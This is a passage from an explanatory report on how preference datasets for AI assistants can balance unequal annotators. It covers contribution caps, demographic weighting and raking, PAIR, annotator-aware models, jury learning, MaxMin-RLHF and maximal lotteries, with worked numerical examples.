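### Skill, enthusiasm and small languages

Heavy contributors may be better at the work. Someone who has ranked 1,000 replies has had more practice at spotting invented facts than someone on their second, and weighting everyone equally would give the beginner's mistakes more influence. This is a good reason not to balance judgements about accuracy, but a weaker one for matters of taste. People whom Kirstain and colleagues describe as experts scored 68.0% when predicting which image a Pick-a-Pic user had chosen, against 56.8% for random guessing. These experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they did not know what the user had in mind. A project could measure skill directly, using questions with known answers, instead of assuming that the most active annotators are the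 most skilled.

Huang and colleagues think MT-bench's experts are probably part of the reason for its stability. But much of the stability may come from wider gaps between the models, since MT-bench ranks only six and uses prompts designed to separate them. The stability therefore may not show that a few skilled judges are better than a large crowd.

Caps can also shrink a volunteer project. In *Kilonova Seekers*, most volunteers completed between 1 and 10 classifications, while the power users completed thousands each. Most power users were also among the most active people on the project's discussion pages, where they helped others. If the project turned them away after 100 tasks, it might lose their advice as well as their labour.

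A cap on messages per person would do the most harm in languages with few contributors. If two people wrote all 82 of OpenAssistant's Bengali messages, a cap of 20 each would have left at most 40, and these would hardly represent Bengali speakers any better because they would still come from the same two people. A project could apply the cap only in languages with many contributors.

Some uses of preference data depend on heavy contributors. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) trains models to predict individual users' choices, using the 631 people with the most comparisons in Pick-a-Pic. It sets aside 50 comparisons per person for testing and trains on the rest, so a cap of 50 would have left no training data. Data that a cap keeps out also can't be recovered, so it often makes sense to collect everything with annotator identifiers and balance it later.

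### Second accounts

A person who reaches a cap can open another account. If 10 of the 50 heavy contributors in the example each used ten accounts, each could still make all 1,000 of their comparisons despite the cap of 100. The dataset would then contain 33,000 comparisons, and its preference for A would rise from 56.3% to 62.7%. The project would also overestimate its effective number of contributors, because it would be counting accounts instead of people.

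Weights of 1/n are even easier to exploit. One heavy contributor who spread 1,000 comparisons across 1,000 accounts would have as much weight as 1,000 people, or half the total in the example. With no balancing, every comparison has equal weight, so the same person would have 1.4% of the influence however many accounts they used, and nobody would have a reason to split their work.

Projects can make it harder for one person to create or use extra accounts. Pick-a-Pic required a Gmail or Discord account and banned people who ran several copies of the site at once or judged images implausibly fast. X requires Community Notes raters to have a verified phone number and an account active for at least six months. Huang and colleagues cite similar proposals for Chatbot Arena, including logins, limits on how fast people can vote, and software to detect malicious votes.

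These checks also deter honest volunteers and create a privacy risk. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* points out that an organisation that limits contributions per person has to retain identifying information it could otherwise delete, and decide how accounts correspond to real people. An open project such as OpenAssistant could publish random identifiers in place of names, but its organisers would still need a private way to tell whether two accounts belonged to the same volunteer.

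## Balancing who contributes, by recruitment or by weights

Limiting how much each person contributes would leave a mostly male pool mostly male. To correct bias from the pool's composition, a project has to recruit people from under-represented groups or give more weight to the members of those groups it already has. Weighting costs almost nothing, but it only amplifies opinions already in the pool. Recruitment can add new ones, though it is expensive and often misses its targets.

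### Recruiting towards targets

Meta's Community Alignment dataset, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, shows how hard balanced recruitment can be even for a rich company. It contains 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 annotators in five countries. Meta's researchers gave the company that hired the annotators target shares for age, gender, ethnicity and education. The ethnicity targets were based on each country's whole population, and the others on its users of generative AI. The hiring company paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

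The recruits still differed considerably from the targets. The researchers wanted equal numbers of men and women, but 69% of the Indian annotators were men. People over 55 made up only 4% of the annotators in India and 12% in the United States. Many people in this age group struggled with the software and needed help by video call. All annotators had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors checked their written explanations in English. This probably made it harder to recruit people with less education outside the United States. Even among the Americans, 42% had at least some postgraduate education.

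Meta's researchers ran a second round of collection in autumn 2025, aimed at the groups the first had missed. They then selected a subset of annotators in each country, 2,215 people in total, to match the targets for age, gender and ethnicity. Every group's share is within five percentage points of its target, except for the over-55s in France and Italy, who are within ten. The researchers could not balance education as well, and they warn against treating the subsets as fully representative.

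The balance came largely from excluding annotators. The published shares imply that the Indian subset kept nearly all the women (about 349 of 359) but only about half the men (418 of 822). The French subset has 225 of the 505 annotators, including all 39 or so who were over 55. Adding more younger annotators would have further reduced the older group's share.

Uneven contribution seems to have been a smaller problem. The most active annotator completed 249 conversations, while the median was 26. Conversations had at most four turns, with one comparison per turn, so no annotator could have made more than about 0.4% of the comparisons.

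Xu and colleagues recommend that makers of preference datasets set quotas for each group and recruit through several channels, but they did not test this advice. Quotas worked for PRISM, which paid its participants, but in a volunteer project a strict quota mostly turns people away. If 89.1% of OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers were men, an even split would have left room for only about 2,900 of them. Publicity aimed at different audiences would have been a better first step, though it gives organisers less control over who joins.

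### When balanced annotators see similar answers

Even a balanced pool of annotators can't express a preference between candidate answers that are alike. If someone tells an assistant that they are struggling with a loss, and all four candidate answers are secular, the dataset won't record that religious annotators wanted comfort that draws on their faith.

Meta's researchers studied how often this happens using two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey, an international survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance of diversity.

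The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the five countries. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had picked two answers that leaned in opposite directions and one that was balanced. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Choices varied widely within each country, but in much the same way in all five. At least on these dimensions, recruiting in more countries would add less variety than recruiting a broader range of people in one.

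The researchers also had 21 leading models answer the prompts. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. This figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because the main analysis excluded every case where someone chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% expected by chance.

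The models' similarity matters for preference data because developers usually generate each candidate answer independently. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four answers contained even one that leaned traditional, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival values. If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be

1 − 0.85^(1/4) ≈ 4%

and an annotator would have to read about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. If some prompts rarely produce traditional answers, it would take even more.

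Negatively correlated sampling makes an answer less likely if the set already has one of the same kind. Meta's researchers did this by asking one model to write all four answers together. Their prompt was "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", followed only by formatting instructions. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%, although the prompt named neither.

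GPT-4o's answers to a user who is procrastinating and wants to chat illustrate the difference. When the model wrote each answer separately, all four contained cheerful agreement and a question about what was on the user's mind or what they were putting off. When it wrote them together, one was an offer to talk through the task, another was a suggestion to spend just five minutes on it, and another was a defense of slowing down and enjoying a conversation.

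More varied candidate answers can reveal existing differences between groups. Suppose religious annotators choose a traditional answer 60 percentage points more often than other annotators when a set includes both traditional and non-traditional answers. The groups' overall rates of choosing traditional answers would differ by 0.15 × 60 = 9 points if 15% of sets included both kinds, and by 36 points if 60% did. With the less varied sets, a researcher might conclude that the groups largely agree and that balancing them hardly matters.

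Meta's researchers then tested whether models could learn these values from different candidate sets. They took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o stand in for an annotator who always chose the answer that leaned furthest towards a given value. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these choices with DPO and other methods. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the DPO-trained model's answers to new prompts leaned further towards the value than the original model's. A rate of 50% means no change.

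| Value | One model, separate answers | 21 models, separate answers | One model, answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Drawing answers from 21 models, as PRISM did, helped much less than asking one model for varied answers. Since the same judge chose the answers in every column, the differences come from the candidate answers and not from who the annotators were.

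This is strong evidence that similar candidates can prevent a model from learning a preference. The evidence for the remedy is weaker, as Meta's researchers acknowledge, because they measured the improvement only on these two dimensions. What counts as diverse also depends on the model, which may omit views that rarely appear in its output or reduce them to stereotypes. OpenAssistant's human writers may also have left out answers that other people would have preferred, and recruiting more varied rankers would not have added them.

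### Weighting the people who took part

A project that already has an unbalanced pool can use post-stratification, which weights each group in a sample so that its share matches its share of the target population. The weight for each member of a group is

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the sample

In OpenAssistant's survey of 270 people, 89.1% identified as male. Reweighting the respondents to match a population that is half male would give each man a weight of 0.50/0.891 = 0.56 and everyone else a weight of 0.50/0.109 = 4.59. The roughly 29 respondents who did not identify as male would then carry half the total weight.

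Weighting makes the results less precise, because they depend more on a few people. The formula for the effective number of contributors also measures this loss. If the weights average one, it becomes

effective number = 270 / (0.891 × 0.56² + 0.109 × 4.59²) ≈ 105

The weighted survey is therefore about as precise as an unweighted survey of 105 people. The margin of error for an evenly divided question would rise from about 6 percentage points to nearly 10.

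The weights and the loss of precision both depend on the target population. If 60% of an assistant's users were men and developers weighted the sample to match, men would get a weight of 0.67 and everyone else 3.67, and the 270 respondents would give about as much precision as 144 equally weighted ones.

Survey researchers often limit extreme weights. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (Barratt, Angeris and Boyd, 2020) describes software that brings the sample as close as possible to the target within set limits, such as keeping every weight between half and twice the average. The paper treats selecting a subset, as Meta's researchers did, as a special case in which the selected people count equally and the rest have a weight of zero.

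Suppose each of the 270 respondents compared a blunt answer with a warm one. Men prefer the blunt answer 60% of the time and everyone else 40%, so its true support in a half-male population is 50%. The table shows the effect of different limits.

| Highest weight allowed | Men's share of the weight | Effective respondents | Expected support for the blunt answer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
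| 1 (no weighting) | 89.1% | 270 | 57.8% | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 78.2% | 241 | 55.6% | 3.2 points |
| 3 | 67.3% | 181 | 53.5% | 3.6 points |
| No limit | 50% | 105 | 50.0% | 4.8 points |

The typical error, counting both bias and chance, falls from 8.4 points without weights to 5.0 with a limit of 3 and 4.8 with no limit. The limit of 3 is almost as accurate as full weighting here, and its result depends less on a few people. But if everyone else preferred the blunt answer 58% of the time, full weighting would increase the typical error from 3.1 points to 4.8, because it would add noise with little bias to remove. In a dataset of several hundred thousand comparisons, this loss of precision would matter mainly for rare topics and small groups.

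OpenAssistant's survey weights would not be safe to use on its preference data, even if the data recorded each ranker's gender, because the sample share in the formula has to be the group's share of the people who made the judgements, not of those who answered the survey. If men answered the survey at twice the rate of others, only about 80% of the volunteers were men. Weights of 0.56 for men and 4.59 for others would then give the others 67% of the total weight and overcorrect the bias.

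When training a reward model, developers should combine these group weights with the 1/n weights that balance contribution. Otherwise, a man could still have more influence than a woman whose group weight is eight times his if she contributed only a tenth as much data.

Developers also need to apply the weights before merging people's rankings. Suppose a project used these weights in majority votes by panels of three drawn from a pool that is 89.1% male. A single panellist who was not a man would outvote two men, 4.59 to 1.12. But about 71% of panels would be all men, and weighting could not change their verdicts. With the preferences in the table above, the blunt answer would win about 57.7% of the merged labels, still well above its true support of 50%. Applying the weights to individual rankings in the reward model's loss avoids this problem.

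### Raking for several traits at once

Balancing several traits by post-stratification quickly produces too many groups. Two genders, four age groups, five ethnic groups and four levels of education make 160 groups, with fewer than two of OpenAssistant's respondents in each on average. The method also requires knowing each group's share of the target population.

Raking needs only the total for each trait. It adjusts the weights to match one trait, then the next, and repeats until the weights hardly change. According to Barratt and colleagues, it is the standard method of many public pollsters. For example, suppose 80 of a pool's 100 annotators are men and 70 are under 35, while the target population is 50% men and 40% people under 35.

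| | Men under 35 | Men 35 and over | Women under 35 | Women 35 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of annotators | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Weight after matching gender | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |
| Weight after matching age | 24 | 20 | 16 | 40 |
| Final weight | 26.4 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 36.4 |

1. Men should have half the total weight, so the project multiplies their weights by 50/80 and women's by 50/20.
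2. People under 35 now have 62.5% of the weight but should have 40%. Multiplying their weights by 40/62.5, and older people's by 60/37.5, corrects this.
3. The age adjustment has reduced the men's share to 44%, so the project matches gender again, then age. After a few rounds both totals are right.

Each of the ten older women ends up with a weight of 3.64, and each young man with 0.44.

Raking can match the totals for age and gender and still get their combinations wrong. If age and gender are unrelated in the target population, women under 35 should have 20% of the weight and older women 30%, but raking gives them 13.6% and 36.4%. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), who describe Meta's software for adjusting biased samples in *balance*, therefore recommend against raking when researchers want to draw conclusions about a subgroup and know the share of each combination. For example, raking would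 be a poor basis for a reward model meant to represent young women, although it might work quite well for the population as a whole.

### PAIR and copied annotations

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether survey weights can correct a model's training data. PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication) converts post-stratification weights to whole numbers and copies annotations accordingly. In the paper's example, six annotators of type A and three of type B label each tweet, but the population is evenly divided between the types.

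1. Type A makes up two thirds of the annotators, so its weight is 0.5/0.667 = 0.75. Type B makes up one third, so its weight is 0.5/0.333 = 1.5.
2. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2 without changing their ratio.
3. PAIR keeps one copy of each type A annotation and two of each type B annotation. Each tweet now has six annotations of each type.

Less convenient weights need a larger multiplier. Weights of 1 and 1.4, for example, would both round to 1 and correct nothing, but multiplying them by five gives 5 and 7.

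Copying counts each of the three type B opinions twice but adds no new people. By the formula for the effective number, the twelve annotations are worth only eight, fewer than the nine the project started with. If the three type B annotators are unusual, copying their opinions makes the problem worse.

Eckman and colleagues tested the method in a simulation, using 3,000 tweets that people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech. For each tweet, they lowered the probability that type A annotators would call it offensive by a fixed amount and raised the probability for type B by the same amount, then generated labels from both types. They varied this amount from 5 to 30 percentage points. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the representative data, two unbalanced versions and the version PAIR had corrected.

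Suppose half of people find a tweet offensive, and the types differ from this average by 20 points in opposite directions.

| Labels per tweet | Expected share of "offensive" labels |
|---|---|
| Representative: 6 type A, 6 type B | 50% |
| Unbalanced: 6 type A, 3 type B | 43% |
| More unbalanced: 9 type A, 3 type B | 40% |
| PAIR: 6 type A, 3 type B copied once | 50% |

Eckman and colleagues measured calibration as the average gap between a model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of annotators who called it offensive. The gap was larger with unbalanced data than with representative data, and it grew as the two types of annotators differed more. PAIR kept the gap close to that of the model trained on representative data.

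PAIR barely changed the models' F1 scores, which measure how well they sort tweets into offensive and inoffensive. A skewed pool rarely changes a tweet's majority label. If 80% of people find a tweet offensive, for instance, the first unbalanced pool would still give it about 73% offensive labels. A developer who checked only F1 scores would have concluded that the mix of annotators didn't matter. But a reward model's scores depend on how large a majority prefers an answer, so a calibration error could affect an assistant even if most annotators still prefer the same answer.

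PAIR did not help on the full set of hate speech labels. Only 16.7% of these labels were positive, and Eckman and colleagues think this rarity hid any effect. Their simulation may also have put the representative data at a disadvantage. If 5% of people call a tweet hateful, and the simulation lowers this probability by 20 points for type A annotators and raises it by 20 points for type B, type A's probability stops at zero while type B's rises to 25%. The average is then 12.5% in the balanced pool and about 8% in the pool of six type A and three type B annotators. The unbalanced pool is closer to the original 5%, which the calibration formula uses as its benchmark. This could explain why the model trained on representative data had the worst average calibration for part of the range.

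When the researchers looked only at tweets that had divided annotators fairly evenly, PAIR seemed to help with hate speech too. These tweets avoid the problem at zero, and a skewed annotator pool is most likely to change the result for them.

The simulation's conditions favoured weighting because annotator type was the only systematic source of disagreement, and the researchers knew each annotator's type and the exact make-up of the population. They also created only one version of each dataset, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The models learned to classify tweets, not to predict which of two answers people prefer. PAIR's result shows that weighting can correct a model when the method's assumptions hold, but not that it would do so for OpenAssistant.

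### When weights fail

Weighting requires accurate information about annotators' traits. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender in language models' output, gives some idea of how accurate this information is for gender. It compared what 1,047 participants reported with Prolific's records and found 34 differences. In 24 of these, the participant chose a category other than male or female, while Prolific recorded their sex as one of the two. The other ten, about 1% of all participants, reported being male in one place and female in the other.

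A few errors in recorded demographics matter more when they put members of a large group into a small one. In a pool that is 89.1% male, misrecording 1% of the men as non-male would make men about 8% of the group recorded as non-male, whose members have by far the largest weights. Eckman and colleagues cite earlier research finding that annotators sometimes give false information about themselves. They are more likely to do this when a false answer would qualify them for paid work.

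Weighting also can't recover the opinions of a group with no members in the pool, and a very small group can supply only a few people's views. Community Alignment, for example, required everyone to know some English, so no weighting scheme could make it represent Brazilians or Indians who know none. Sarig and colleagues make the same point about a survey of North America that reaches only people in the United States. Such a survey can't represent Canadians, however much the researchers know about the respondents.

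The hardest condition to meet is that, among people with the same recorded traits, the chance of taking part must not depend on the answers they would give. Survey researchers call this the missing-at-random assumption. An open AI project could easily violate it, since people interested in AI are more likely to join and may also want different things from an assistant.

Suppose interest in AI is the only thing that affects whether people like blunt answers. Enthusiasts prefer them 70% of the time and everyone else 45%. If 10% of the target population are enthusiasts, the blunt answer's true support is

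0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 45% = 47.5%

If 90% of the volunteers are enthusiasts, its support among them is 67.5%, which is off by 20 points. If enthusiasts make up the same share of male volunteers as of the others, weighting by gender doesn't reduce this error and makes the estimate less precise.

Weighting could also increase the error. A woman might need an unusually strong interest in AI to join a project full of young men. If every woman who volunteered were an enthusiast but only 80% of the men were, the unweighted support would be about 65.5%. Giving women half the total weight would raise it to 67.5%, further from the true figure, even though the weighted pool would be balanced by gender.

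Sarig and colleagues describe a famous failure of this kind, the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll. The American magazine sent the poll to 10 million people, received about 2.4 million replies, and predicted that Alfred Landon would easily defeat President Roosevelt, who won by a large margin. The mailing lists under-represented poorer voters, which weighting replies by income might have partly corrected. But later research suggests that most of the error arose because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply, and income weights would not correct for that difference among voters with the same income.

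A project could weight for interest in AI as it does for other traits. It would have to ask volunteers about their interest in the same way as a good survey of the target population did. It would also need enough volunteers with little interest in AI, who are the least likely to join.

Eckman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to begin with traits that affect both who takes part and how they judge, instead of using whatever demographics are available. For OpenAssistant, interest in AI or age might be a better choice than gender. Age mattered most of the three traits that HUMAINE compared.

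### The privacy cost

Volunteers who rank a few answers may not want to state their age, ethnicity and politics. If those who refuse differ from those who agree, the weights will introduce a new bias. Eckman and colleagues point out that collecting this information may also require ethics board approval.

Publishing the traits could expose people even if the dataset omits their names. If OpenAssistant added age, gender and education to its author identifiers, a reader might recognise one of the few people who wrote in a small language, and then read everything else that person wrote.

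Publishing only the weights reduces the risk but does not remove it. In the simplest OpenAssistant example, a weight of 4.59 shows that someone did not identify as male. If the weights are based on several traits, an unusual weight might belong to only one or two people. A project could instead keep the traits and weights private, train the weighted reward model itself, and publish only the model. But outsiders could not then check the weights or choose a different target population.

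## Training models that keep annotators apart

Caps and weights change how much each person counts towards the average, but the reward model still learns one score for each answer. Developers can instead keep track during training of who made each judgement, and decide openly afterwards how to combine people's views. They could then give the women in a mostly male pool half the weight in the result, and change that share later without collecting new data.

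### Estimating annotators' biases

Some researchers model annotators in order to remove the differences between them. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) studied Wikipedia comments, each labelled by about ten people. Of the comments that both women and men had labelled, women called 16.4% toxic and men 12.1%. Of those that both native and non-native English speakers had labelled, native speakers called 16.9% toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%.

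Their method, GroupAnno, assumes that every comment has one true label. An annotator's sensitivity is the chance that they flag a toxic comment, and their specificity is the chance that they pass a harmless one. GroupAnno models both in the same way:

annotator's expected sensitivity = overall average + effect of each of their groups + individual effect

Neither the true labels nor the biases are known, so the algorithm estimates each from the other.

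1. It starts by taking the share of annotators who flagged a comment as the probability that the comment is toxic.
2. It estimates the annotators' biases from these probabilities and trains a classifier on them.
3. It revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the classifier and the estimated biases, then repeats the last two steps.

A flag multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by the annotator's sensitivity / (1 − specificity). If an annotator has a sensitivity of 80%, their flag multiplies the odds by 16 when their specificity is 95%, but by only 4 when it is 80%.

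On the toxicity data, the resulting classifier was 96.2% accurate, compared with 95.8% for a similar method that modelled individuals but not groups. The group effects are most useful for annotators who have given few labels, since the algorithm can use them to make a reasonable first guess about a new annotator.

GroupAnno is a poor fit for preferences, where there may be no true label to find. Its first estimates come from the annotator pool itself. If most annotators are men, and women flag more comments than men do, the algorithm may treat women as over-flagging and discount their flags, which would entrench the majority's standard. The method makes more sense for factual mistakes, which everyone would want to remove.

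### Predicting each annotator's judgement

Multi-annotator models predict how each person would judge a text, without assuming that the text has one true label. One design, used in the basic version of the model in Orlikowski and colleagues' 2023 study, gives every annotator a separate final layer. Each layer is trained only on its own annotator's labels, so it learns little about someone who supplied few.

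Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, tried to fix this by representing each annotator as a vector, a list of numbers that the model learns:

prediction = shared classifier(text vector + annotator vector)

The annotators share one classifier, so its predictions for someone who labeled few texts benefit from the other annotators' labels. Training also moves annotators' vectors closer together when they gave the same text the same label, and further apart when they gave it different labels.

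The table shows F1 scores on tweets that 819 annotators labelled for offensiveness. The first column of scores averages over annotators, and the second pools all judgements, which gives prolific annotators more weight.

| Model | Each annotator counts once | Each judgement counts once |
|---|---|---|
| One model of the majority label | 66.8 | 72.0 |
| Separate layer for each annotator | 61.9 | 74.2 |
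| Vector for each annotator | 69.7 | 77.4 |

Separate layers score higher than the majority model when the scores are pooled, but clearly lower when each annotator counts once. Mokhberian and colleagues also compared the quarter of annotators with the fewest labels against the rest. The gap in performance was 0.14 with separate layers, 0.06 with vectors and 0.03 with the majority model. On their two other datasets, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

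On the same tweets, the majority model performed worse for the quarter of annotators who agreed least with the majority than for everyone else. The gap was 0.14, compared with 0.07 for both of the other designs.

### Choosing a jury

Once a model can predict individual annotators' judgments, someone still has to decide how to combine the predictions. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) leaves this decision to the person using the model. A moderator might ask for a jury of six women and six men, or reserve four seats for Black jurors.

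1. The model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment.
2. The software fills the seats at random with annotators who fit the description, and averages their predicted ratings.
3. It repeats this for 100 juries and reports the median result, along with how often the juries disagreed.

This resembles post-stratification, applied after training instead of before it. For example, the blunt reply that had 57.8% support in a mostly male pool would have 50% on a jury of six men and six others, if the model predicts the jurors correctly. The moderator can also change the jury to suit the subject, for example by adding women when a comment is about women. The software can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict.

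Gordon and colleagues trained their model on 107,620 social media comments. Five people rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, drawn from a pool of 17,280 annotators who averaged about 31 ratings each. On new comments, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, against 0.90 for a standard classifier that ignores who is judging. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

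A version given each annotator's demographic groups but not their identity had an error of 0.81, so group labels alone accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Even that may be an overestimate, because the annotators in the test had also appeared in training. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics help with such annotators partly because a rare combination of traits identifies one person.

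Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. The juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White members and 31.5 times its share of non-binary members. Compared with the standard classifier, they changed an average of 14% of the verdicts on whether a comment was toxic, mostly on divisive comments. But some verdicts would probably have changed whoever sat on the jury, because the jury verdicts came from a different model. To isolate the effect of the moderators' choices, the researchers would have had to use the same model to compare the moderators' juries with one that matched the dataset.

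### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach trains the assistant to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take this from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory. If π is a policy, meaning a way of answering prompts, they look for

the π that maximises: (minimum over groups of π's expected reward for that group) − β × drift penalty

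where each group has its own reward model. Suppose that 80% of people like blunt answers and 20% like warm ones, and an assistant can also give a mixed answer that opens with some sympathy and then gets to the point.

| Answer | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Warm | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Mixed | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |

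If we ignore the drift penalty, maximising the average gives blunt answers, and maximising the minimum gives mixed ones. Maximising the minimum doesn't depend on the size of the groups, so a skewed pool can't change the result as long as both groups are present and well modelled. But if only 1% of people liked warm answers, their scores would rise by five points while everyone else's fell by three, and the average would drop from 9.92 to 7.

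Chakraborty and colleagues group annotators without needing group labels. Their algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best fits all of that person's choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats. It then improves the assistant step by step, each time for the group that is currently worst off.

A single reward model can serve a minority badly. In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is below chance.

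The evidence for the remedy is weaker. On one pair of groups, the MaxMin assistant's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. An assistant trained on ten-to-one data scored 55% and 45%. However, the MaxMin reward models were trained on equal groups, so this comparison does not show that the method can protect a minority's preferences in a skewed pool. An ordinary assistant trained on equal groups is a fairer comparison, and it scored 56% and 52%. There were only 50 test prompts, so some of the remaining difference could be due to chance.

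In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators liked positive film reviews and 20% liked short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because the two preferences are compatible, whereas preferences for blunt and warm answers conflict much more directly.

Scores are also hard to compare across groups. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for one group would leave its predictions unchanged. But it would make that group look better off, and could change which group the algorithm prioritizes. Developers have to choose a common zero and scale, because the preference comparisons don't determine one.

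Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid the problem of the zero by comparing losses, which depend only on the gaps between rewards. (Their method is also abbreviated GRPO, but is unrelated to the GRPO in Ali and colleagues' experiment.) They adapt DPO to minimise the loss of the group with the highest loss. For each comparison, the algorithm raises the weight of the group it came from according to the loss, corrects for how much data that group supplied, and then updates the model using the new weights. They report that this improved results for the worst-performing groups on survey data about global opinions and narrowed the differences between groups.

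Using losses has its own drawback, because the algorithm may keep giving weight to a group whose members disagree even when the model of that group can't be improved. If a group's members split 50–50 on every question, no model of the group as a whole can bring its average loss below ln 2, or 0.69, while a perfect model of a group that splits 90–10 has a loss of 0.33. A group of careless annotators would get extra weight for the same reason.

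The method also adds the group's name or number to the prompt, so the assistant needs to know which group a user belongs to. Ramesh and colleagues accept that protecting the worst-off group may be too conservative and lower average performance, and explore a compromise between the two aims. *MPO* (2025) proposes a way to combine preferences that takes less compute. It describes MaxMin-RLHF as unstable to train, because the objectives compete, and compute-intensive, because it needs several reward models and reinforcement learning.

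### Learning one person's preferences from a few comparisons

An assistant that talks to one person at a time doesn't always need a compromise. It can use a reward model with an extra input z, a vector that describes the person's tastes:

P(this person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B, z) − r(A, z)))

Variational preference learning trains a second network, an encoder, to estimate a range of plausible values for z from a few of the person's comparisons. Training rewards the encoder for values that make the person's choices probable and penalises it for moving far from a prior, the range used before any of the person's choices are known. The model therefore needs no retraining for a new person, as long as they supply a few comparisons.

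A few choices can help identify what a new user prefers. In a simplified example with two types of people, those who prefer warmth pick the warm answer 70% of the time and those who prefer bluntness pick it 30% of the time. Three warm picks in a row are then 0.7³/0.3³ ≈ 12.7 times as likely from someone who prefers warmth as from someone who prefers bluntness.

| Share of the pool who love warmth | Probability that the user loves warmth, after one warm choice | After three |
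|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 10% | 21% | 59% |

After a user has made three choices, a model trained on a balanced pool can predict the next one almost correctly. If only 10% of the pool prefers warm answers, the model estimates after the same three choices that the user has about a 53% chance of choosing the warm answer next, while the true figure for someone who prefers warmth is 70%. This composition bias fades as the user makes more comparisons, but a user who makes only one or two gets an assistant that mostly reflects the preferences of the people who trained it.

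Tests that use only prolific annotators provide little evidence of how well a method works for occasional ones. *Personalize at Test Time*, for example, uses only Pick-a-Pic's heaviest contributors, who are unusually easy to model. The models with separate layers are better evidence of the risk to occasional users because they performed worst for the annotators with the fewest labels, although they classified tweets rather than choosing between answers.

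### Changing the voting rule

A developer can also keep the votes and change the way of counting them. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, apply this to choosing among finished models, which is simpler than training one. For each pair of models they calculate a margin:

margin of i over j = (wins of i − wins of j) / comparisons between them

A maximal lottery picks a model at random, with probabilities set so that the chosen model wins, on average, at least half its comparisons with any rival. If one model beats every other, the lottery always picks it. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the lottery divides the probability among them, because any fixed choice would lose to one of the others.

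A maximal lottery ignores duplicates, unlike the Borda count that Bradley-Terry training follows. In the earlier example, adding a clumsy paraphrase of the blunt answer lifted the blunt answer above the warm one under Borda. The warm answer still beats both rivals 60–40, so a maximal lottery would choose it with or without the paraphrase. But the lottery also ignores how strongly people feel, so for the three students applying to college, it would still choose essay tips over the grant information.

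The ordinary lottery can also be very sensitive to who votes. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Each preference is held by 80% to 20%. If English speakers have 51% of the weight, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 and the lottery always picks model 1. If they have 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, which creates a cycle, and the lottery picks models 1 and 3 with a probability of 49.5% each.

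Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the lowest win rate over a range of possible mixes of groups. The parameter ρ sets how much weight can shift between groups. When ρ is 0, the result is an ordinary maximal lottery. When ρ is 1, the range includes every possible mix, even one made up of a single group.

The tests used 37,109 votes from LMArena, 71% of them on English prompts, and HUMAINE's votes. On LMArena, the ordinary lottery selected Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one also gave some probability to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, larger values of ρ raised the win rate in the groups the lottery served worst and modestly lowered it in those it served best.

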